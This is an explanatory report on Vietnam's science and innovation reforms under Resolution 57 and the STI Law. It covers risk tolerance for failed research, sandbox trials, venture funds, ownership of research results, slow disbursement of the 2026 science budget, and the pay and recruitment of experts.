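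Researchers must still update an online platform at least once a month and submit a progress report at least once a year. The authority in charge also evaluates each project at least once a year and can stop its funding if it finds poor progress or a breach of procedure. This is lighter oversight than approving every step, but much heavier than checking only the final result. To Lam said scientists lose half their time to paperwork. Whether they get that time back will depend on how long the monthly updates take.

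Article 5 also requires research in medicine, biotechnology and AI to keep the technology under human supervision and control at all times. The article does not define control or give a test for it, so a laboratory training a language model cannot tell from it whether a person must approve what the model does or only be able to switch it off.

### Payment by results

The STI Law allows the state to pay a fixed sum for a finished product. If a research body commits to delivering one, Article 63 lets it decide how to spend the money and account for the total rather than each item. The Vietnamese word for this kind of contract is *khoán*, as in Khoán 10, the 1988 farm reform that To Lam compared with Resolution 57. Under both kinds of contract, the farmer or scientist promises an output and chooses how to produce it.

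A weaker version fixes the sum for each part of the research. It leaves out equipment, foreign travel and outside services that have no standard price, so researchers must account for these separately.

Decree 267 limits the stronger version to organisations that have led at least three state-funded projects in national programmes to successful completion in the past five years. This protects the budget from organisations that promise products they cannot make, but it also excludes most young companies and new laboratories, which might gain the most from simpler accounting.

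### A chip that doesn't work

Article 9 of the STI Law covers research that fails. Suppose a public institute receives 50 billion dong, about USD 1.9 million, to design a chip that manages electric motorbike batteries. The team follows every rule, but the finished chips overheat and the project ends without a usable product.

Under Decree 267 this is a "technological risk", which covers technology that is unstable or does not work as intended. Before the project started, the institute had to identify what might go wrong and set aside resources to deal with it. It also had to report serious problems as soon as they appeared. When the project ends, experts compare the results with the contract and consider whether the failed work produced useful data. The authority then checks the spending and the procedures, and closes the contract.

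If everything is in order, Article 9 has these effects:

| Who | Excused from | Not excused from |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | Repaying money it spent properly; administrative penalties; compensating the state | Returning money it must hand back under other rules; claims from third parties |
| The researchers | Administrative penalties; compensating the state | Claims from third parties |
| The officials who approved and managed the project | Administrative penalties; civil liability for the failed result | Breaches of the approval and management rules |

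Article 9 protects researchers only against claims for damage to the state. If an institute's test chip starts a fire in the workshop next door, the institute can still owe its neighbour compensation. For criminal liability, the article refers to the Penal Code, which already had an exemption for research risks.

The researchers lose their protection if they commit fraud, intentionally break the law or misuse the money. An honest team could also lose it through carelessness, because Article 9 protects only those who have "fully complied" with procedures, and the decree's chapter on risk does not distinguish a missed monthly update from a serious breach.

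Even an excused failure hurts the institute. The chip project won't count towards the three successes it needs for a fixed-sum contract, and the STI Law also ties future budgets to past results. A director who wants to protect next year's funding therefore still has a reason to prefer safe projects, a habit Article 9 was meant to break.

### Doubts about what counts as risk

Some scholars and deputies had questioned the definition while the law was still a draft. In *Perfecting the “risk acceptance” policy in scientific research*, an article in the Party newspaper Nhan Dan, Professor Nguyen Dinh Duc of Vietnam National University, Hanoi warned that officials would struggle to apply the policy unless the law itself defined risk. Nguyen Phuong Tuan, vice-chairman of the Assembly's science committee, replied that technology changes faster than the Assembly can amend a law. He wanted principles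 in the law and details in decrees, and the Assembly agreed with him.

Decree 267 addresses some of the concerns. Nguyen Van Khoi, of the National Economics University, told Nhan Dan that his team had to stop a policy study when the province involved suspended its investment. The decree's list of accepted risks now includes policy changes, along with disproved hypotheses, epidemics, staff shortages and products that fail to sell.

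However, in the English translation, the decree accepts only "unforeseen" risks but also requires researchers to identify risks in advance. If the chip team had listed overheating in its proposal, an inspector could argue that the failure was foreseen. If it had not, the inspector could argue that the team had failed to assess the risks properly. A sensible reading would cover any risk the team took reasonable steps to control, but a scientist whose career is at stake may not want to rely on that reading.

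It also matters who decides whether people followed the rules. Tuan proposed an independent committee with legal authority, including several members from outside the institution that did the research. Under Decree 267, the experts must have no conflict of interest, but the authority that manages the project chooses them. That authority may want the experts to find that everyone followed the rules, since its own officials also need the protection of Article 9. Officials who approve research still fear what auditors and police investigators, who have no such interest, might conclude years later.

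### Trials of new products

The STI Law has separate rules for the regulatory sandbox. A company can apply to test a product that existing law does not cover or would not allow, within a limited area and period. A trial can last up to three years, and the authority can extend it once by up to three more. The authority then decides whether to continue the trial or propose permanent rules.

Article 22 protects officials more than companies. Suppose a delivery drone on trial falls and breaks a pedestrian's arm. If both the company and the officials who licensed the trial followed the rules, neither has to compensate the state for its losses. The company must still compensate the pedestrian, but the officials and their agency do not have to. They lose this protection if they knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not take proper steps against it.

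This arrangement makes sense because an official gains little from approving a trial and could lose a career over it, so without protection the safest choice is always to refuse. But the arrangement leaves the pedestrian dependent on the company's ability to pay. Article 23 requires companies to warn participants, protect their data and handle complaints. It does not list insurance among their duties, and a start-up might have no money left to pay her by the time she wins her case.

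### Letting public investors lose money

Article 40 applies the same tolerance of failure to investment. It provides for a National Venture Investment Fund and lets provinces set up their own funds to buy stakes in start-ups. These funds must keep total losses across their whole portfolio below a limit that the authorities approve, but they do not have to preserve their capital every year or on every deal.

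Under Article 40, inspectors look at a fund's whole portfolio, and managers who followed the rules honestly do not have to pay for losses outside their control. Suppose a fund puts 10 billion dong into each of ten start-ups. Eight fail, one returns its 10 billion, and one returns 150 billion, so the fund turns 100 billion dong into 160 billion. If inspectors judged each deal separately, the managers would have to explain eight losses of state money, and they would probably stop investing in start-ups.

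The same protection could make it easier to hide favours, because most start-ups fail and a bad investment in a friend's company looks much like bad luck. The law requires public reports and independent assessment of the funds, so much depends on how independent the assessors are. According to Vietnam Investment Review, the ministry and the World Bank agreed in June 2026 to work together on venture capital. This may bring in some outside experience.

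### Who owns the results

Under Article 25, rights to the results of state-funded research pass automatically to the organisation that did the work, without it having to apply for them or pay the state back. Decree 267 gives private bodies full ownership of the results, while public universities and institutes get the right to manage, use and sell them. Researchers receive at least 30% of the profit from selling or licensing the results as a bonus. The United States made a similar change in 1980, when the Bayh–Dole Act let universities own inventions from federally funded research.

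The exceptions reflect the Politburo's wish for self-reliance and security. If a majority foreign-owned company does the research, a Vietnamese state body receives the rights to the publicly funded part. The defence and security ministries take over results in their fields that outside bodies produce. For technologies on the high-tech priority list, Vietnamese organisations get at least twelve months of priority access before anyone can transfer the results abroad.

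The state can also let someone else use the results of fully state-funded research if the owner has not applied them within three years. The ministry has admitted that much research never becomes a product, and this rule addresses that weakness. It could disadvantage slow fields such as drug development, where three years without a product is normal, unless officials count further testing as applying the results.

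### The other laws

Vu Hai Quan told a conference that by July 2026 the ministry had helped the Government to submit ten laws and had proposed 33 decrees since Resolution 57, according to Viet Nam News' *Unblocking funding for science, technology and innovation* (2026). He said one of the biggest obstacles now was getting ministries, provinces and businesses to understand the rules and apply them consistently. Besides the STI Law, the four most important laws were all passed in 2025. The Law on Digital Technology Industry, of 14 June, offers incentives to digital and semiconductor companies and gives digital assets legal status. The Law on Artificial Intelligence, of 10 December, sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for their developers and users. The amended Law on High Technology, passed the same day, governs which technologies and companies qualify for state support, including strategic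 technologies. The Law on Digital Transformation, of 11 December, sets common rules for moving government, business and society onto digital systems.

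## How much is to be spent on research and talent, and is the money being used?

Vietnam's state has budgeted far more for science since Resolution 57, but by late October 2026 it had paid out less than a quarter of that year's science budget.

### Three spending targets

The Politburo set three spending targets. By 2030, spending on research and development should reach 2% of GDP, counting money from companies as well as the state. Every year, the state should give at least 3% of its budget to science, innovation and digital transformation together. It should also spend at least 15% of its science budget on research into strategic technologies.

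Much digital spending, such as on a province's land database or document system, isn't research, so the state can meet the 3% target without bringing the country much closer to the 2% target.

Vietnam is far from its target of spending 2% of GDP on research and development. UNESCO's data put spending at about 0.4% of GDP in 2021, which fits To Lam's "less than 0.7%". The 2026 budget for science, innovation and digital transformation is VND95 trillion (USD 3.6 billion), or roughly 0.7% of GDP, and about 60% of it is for science and technology. Even if all of that 60% paid for research, the state would supply only about 0.4% of GDP. The other 1.6% is four times the share of GDP that the whole country spent in 2021. At the economy's present size, it comes to more than VND200 trillion a year, and companies would have to supply most of it.

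### How much has the budget grown?

According to VietNamNet, the state budgeted about VND12 trillion a year for science and technology before the resolution. For the wider field, it budgeted VND75 trillion in 2025 and VND95 trillion in 2026, and it projects VND120 trillion for 2027. The first figure covers much less than the others, so the roughly eightfold difference between it and the 2026 budget is not a like-for-like increase.

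Science minister Vu Hai Quan explained the difference to the National Assembly on 12 November 2026. The old VND12 trillion covered only recurrent spending on science (running costs, not investment), according to Báo Chính phủ's *Bộ trưởng Bộ KH&CN* (2026). The new totals add investment, innovation and digital transformation, some of which the state was already paying for under other headings. The science part of the 2026 budget is about VND57 trillion, less than five times the old figure, and the like-for-like rise must be smaller still because the new figure includes investment. The increase of about 27% from 2025 to 2026 is a safer guide to growth.

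The state has allocated enough money to meet the 3% target. Viet Nam News' *Resolution 57* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at about 3% of all state spending. But the Politburo's target is for what the state allocates, so unspent money counts towards it.

### Following the 2026 money

Once the budget is approved, the Government assigns money to ministries and provinces, which allocate it to particular units and tasks. The money counts as disbursed only when it is paid out. The June figures below come from a Government report quoted in Viet Nam News' *Slow disbursement remains key hurdle to implementing Resolution 57* (2026), and the October figure comes from the science ministry.

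| Stage | VND trillion | Share of the approved budget |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for 2026 | 95 | 100% |
| Assigned, as reported in June | 82.75 | 87% |
| Allocated, as reported in June | 71 | 75% |
| Paid out by 10 June | 8.7 | 9% |
| Paid out by 26 October | 21.7 | 23% |

VND8.7 trillion is 9% of the approved budget and 12% of the allocated money, but the ministry usually cites much higher rates. It said disbursement had reached 23.19% by mid-June, up from 14.78% a month earlier.

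The ministry seems to calculate the disbursement rate from a smaller budget. Báo Chính phủ's *Thúc tiến độ giải ngân kinh phí KHCN, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2026) reports that by 26 October agencies had paid out VND21.7 trillion of a "usable" budget of VND52.7 trillion, or 41.18%. If the ministry calculated the June rate in the same way, the usable budget in June was about VND37.5 trillion (8.7 ÷ 0.2319), and both June figures can be right.

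It is unclear why the usable budget in October was so much smaller than the VND71 trillion that agencies had allocated by June. The minister said the rate covers only the budget in the State Treasury's statistics, so some spending may not be counted.

The choice of denominator also makes the rate easy to improve. The rate may not fall when a province never decides how to use its money, and it can rise when an agency returns money. In November, deputy Hoang Minh Hieu told the Assembly that agencies had proposed returning or cancelling more than VND8 trillion. If all of that was in the usable budget, cancelling it would have raised October's rate from 41% to almost 49% without any extra payments.

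Hieu used a larger total of more than VND104 trillion, which probably includes money carried over from 2025. He calculated that agencies had spent only about a fifth of it, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Bộ trưởng Vũ Hải Quân lý giải vì sao giải ngân vốn* (2026), and added that more than VND18 trillion still had no detailed allocation.

The latest national rate, for 30 October, is 42.12%. The rates for innovation and digital transformation were 27.98% and 29.90%, so the rate for science must have been well above the average.

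Agencies spend other state investment much faster. By 30 November they had disbursed 83.5% of the public investment the Prime Minister had assigned for 2026, according to Báo Chính phủ's *Kết quả chấm điểm giải ngân vốn đầu tư công* (2026). The closest comparable figure for science, payments as a share of the assigned budget, was about 26% in late October. The science figure is a month older and its budget also includes running costs, but neither difference is likely to explain so large a gap.

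### Directive 29

On 16 July 2026 Prime Minister Le Minh Hung issued Directive 29, which ordered ministries and provinces to pay out all the money allocated for the year by the end of December. According to Viet Nam News' *PM orders faster implementation of science, technology, digital transformation agenda* (2026), the directive made the heads of agencies directly answerable for progress and spending, and required them to sort their projects into those ready to start, those held up and those no longer feasible. It also required the finance and science ministries to simplify the rules on budgets, payment and settling accounts.

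Agencies' payments rose from about VND1.6 trillion a month before 10 June to about VND2.9 trillion a month between then and 26 October. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the directive, because Vietnamese agencies normally pay more of their bills late in the year.

They were still far from the directive's goal. To spend the rest of the usable budget by 31 December, they would have had to pay out VND31 trillion in 66 days, about five times as fast as between June and October. A late rush is possible in some places. Da Nang, one of the faster places, had paid out VND697 billion by late October and, according to VietTimes' *Đà Nẵng giải ngân gần 1.332 tỷ đồng cho khoa học* (2026), VND1,332 billion by 19 November, though the two counts may differ in scope. But it still had almost a third of its money left.

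### How much goes to strategic technologies?

In June 2026 finance minister Ngo Van Tuan complained that the budget did too little for strategic technologies. He said research on them received only about 1.5% of the money, and innovation another 1.5%. Science and technology received around 60% and digital transformation 38.5%. These shares add up to 101.5%, so at least one is slightly inaccurate.

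Strategic research received about VND1.4 trillion, which is 1.5% of the whole VND95 trillion and about 2.5% of science spending. That is about a sixth of the Politburo's target, which is 15% of science spending, or roughly VND8.6 trillion.

The real gap may be smaller, because the budget could list some grants for strategic research, such as a university laboratory's work on chip materials, as ordinary science. Officials could also close much of the gap on paper by relabelling such grants.

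### Why payments are slow

In his answer to the Assembly, Quan gave four causes. The budget had grown suddenly, and most of the laws that carry out Resolution 57 took effect only in late 2025 or 2026. Scientists used to propose their own topics, but projects must now start from a practical problem, which takes longer to define. Agencies were also weak at organising the work.

The finance ministry puts more weight on late allocation and on general spending rules. It has proposed changes to the laws on public investment, procurement and tax. The current rules suit construction better than research, because a research team may not know which instrument it needs until its first experiment fails.

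Many delays begin before procurement. In Viet Nam News' *Turning $3.6b in science investment into real-world value* (2026), the science ministry's planning department says that some proposals do not make clear what they would produce or cost, so reviewers keep sending them back. Other proposals are too ambitious. Báo Chính phủ's *Gỡ 'điểm nghẽn' giải ngân, khơi thông nguồn lực* (2026) describes provinces with largely agricultural economies registering to research semiconductors, large language models and quantum technology. The Ministry of Public Security commented that provinces do not have to master every technology and could apply or adapt those developed elsewhere.

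Most provinces had also failed to allocate 3% of their own budgets to the field by June. This is a separate problem from slow payment, since a province that allocated only 1% and spent all of it would have a disbursement rate of 100%.

Disbursement rates vary widely between provinces. By 26 October Hue had disbursed 65.21% of its usable budget and Tuyen Quang 65.17%, while the average for all provinces was 38.49%. The science ministry concludes that local leaders' initiative makes a large difference, since every province works under the same laws. Tuyen Quang supports this conclusion, because it is a poor mountain province without a large research sector. But the rates don't measure what the money bought, and a province can buy computers much faster than it can finish a research project.

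### Why officials are still afraid

The planning department also says that some officials hesitate to use the new rules because they fear making mistakes and taking responsibility. Article 9 of the STI Law was supposed to reduce that fear by excusing honest failure in research.

Much of the money is held up over decisions that don't involve research, so Article 9 doesn't protect the officials who make them. For example, a commune official might buy software for handling residents' applications, and an inspector might decide two years later that the price was too high. Many decisions in digital transformation, which gets almost two-fifths of the budget, are of this kind.

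Officials also have little experience of how inspectors and courts will treat the new protection, since few projects approved under the law can have finished yet. In January 2024 a Hanoi court sentenced Chu Ngoc Anh, a former science minister, to three years in prison over a Covid-19 test kit that came from state-funded research and ended up with a private company. That case involved breaches of the rules on state property, which Article 9 would not excuse, but officials who read about it may well decide it is safer not to sign anything.

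Directive 29 increases the risk to officials of leaving money unspent while doing little to reduce the risk of spending it. They therefore have a reason to choose standard equipment with a published price and complete paperwork, which raises the disbursement rate and is easy to defend but may do little for research. The deputy Nguyen Thi Thu Dung raised a similar worry when she asked Quan how he would prevent wasteful spending aimed only at meeting a target.

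### The Government's reply

Quan's defence is that financial reform takes time because each change affects many other laws. At a conference in July, he cited Nafosted, the national research fund, as an example of progress, according to Viet Nam News. The fund used to depend on the ordinary budget process and mostly supported basic research. It now operates as a financial fund and can support a project from early research to a prototype.

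The defence is partly convincing. Digital transformation has one of the lowest disbursement rates, and in June the ministry was still completing the guidance for the law that governs it. But new laws cannot explain why Hue disburses so much faster than the average province. A rising rate is not strong evidence of recovery either, because the cumulative total can only grow during the year.

National Assembly deputies asked harder questions than most state media, but no independent audit of the programme is available to settle the matter. Researchers at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore have described a similar fear of making decisions across Vietnam's bureaucracy and linked it to the Party's anti-corruption campaign. If they are right, better science laws will not be enough to get the money spent.

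Hieu also asked why the ministry wanted VND120 trillion for 2027 when agencies could not spend the money they had. Quan said the ministry would help provinces prepare their budgets and build an online system for reviewing them. Nguyễn (2026) observed in *Gỡ điểm nghẽn giải ngân cho khoa học, công nghệ* that when Dung pressed Quan for a breakthrough in 2027, Quan gave more causes of the delay but no further solution. There is a case for some increase, since projects approved in 2026 will need payments in later years. The 3% target also pushes the budget up whenever total state spending grows, whether or not agencies are ready to use the money.

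### Researchers, papers and patents

The Politburo wants 12 people working in research, development and innovation for every 10,000 people by 2030. UNESCO counted about 7.8 researchers per 10,000 people in Vietnam in 2021, in full-time equivalents. A lecturer who spends half her time on research, for example, counts as half a researcher. By that measure, Vietnam would need more than 40,000 additional full-time researchers. But the Politburo did not say how to count these workers. If every part-time researcher and technician counted as one person, Vietnam would be much closer to the target and might already have met it.

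Resolution 57 also sets a target of having 40 to 50 science and technology organisations in regional and international rankings, but does not name the rankings. The British firm QS listed 25 Vietnamese universities in the Asian ranking it published in November 2025. Other rankings also include research institutes, so whether the target is met could depend on which rankings are used.

The resolution calls for international publications to grow by 10% a year, which would take Vietnam from roughly 20,000 papers in the Scopus database in 2024 to about 35,000 in 2030. Universities can raise this number without doing more research. In 2023 the Vietnamese press reported that Dinh Cong Huong, a mathematician at Quy Nhon University, had been paid to publish papers under the names of two other universities.

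The target is for patent applications and grants to rise by 16–18% a year, or about 2.5-fold over the same six years. In the early 2020s foreign applicants filed roughly nine in ten patent applications in Vietnam, so foreign companies protecting their products could meet the target with little change in Vietnamese invention. The goal of commercialising 8–10% of patents is closer to what the Politburo wants, but Quan told the Assembly that commercialisation remains limited and that agencies struggle to value intellectual property from state-funded research.

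### Chief engineers and their pay

Article 53 of the STI Law provides for a post of Chief Engineer, for people who can lead large national projects. Such a project might involve several institutes and companies, which may belong to different ministries, and somebody has to decide how their work fits together. For a new railway signalling system, for example, one team might write the software, another design the radio equipment and a factory build the hardware.

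In July 2026 Nafosted drafted a circular on pay for strategic technology projects. Viet Nam News' *Resolution 57 drives new policies to unlock resources for strategic technologies* (2026) lists the proposed monthly ceilings:

| Role | Ceiling per month |
|---|---|
| Chief engineer | VND300 million (about USD 11,500) |
| Chief architect | VND250 million |
| Project leader or council chair | VND150 million |
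| Participating scientist or expert | VND40 million |

The ministry does not appear to have adopted the circular yet. The draft would also let a project set aside up to 10% of its funding for unexpected costs and pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem.

Nafosted based the ceilings on pay in Singapore and other advanced countries, adjusted for Vietnam's lower prices. It set the chief engineer's ceiling higher than that benchmark because such people are scarce. The price adjustment makes sense for someone who already lives in Hanoi, but less for an engineer abroad who has a mortgage in dollars or would have to pay for an international school.

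The pay ceiling for ordinary scientists, about USD 1,500 a month, may matter more than the top salaries, since ordinary scientists will do most of the work. Top salaries could also take up much of the present budget. A hundred chief engineers on the maximum salary for their post would cost VND360 billion a year, about a quarter of what strategic research received in 2026.

### Bringing experts to Vietnam

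The Politburo also asked for special rules on citizenship, housing, land ownership and working conditions to attract overseas Vietnamese and foreign experts. Some are already in place. In 2025 the National Assembly made it easier for overseas Vietnamese to regain citizenship while keeping another nationality, and its law on the digital technology industry exempts some specialists from income tax for five years. A Government decree of September 2025 lets agencies negotiate pay with experts from abroad.

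These measures address experts' personal lives more than their work. A chip designer who moves from California to Da Nang on a good salary may still wait months for a laboratory to buy test equipment.

There is no national count of the experts who have come under the new terms. A useful count would separate those who moved to Vietnam from those who visit or advise online, and show how many stayed after their first contract. Ho Chi Minh City's earlier schemes offered experts special pay but recruited few.
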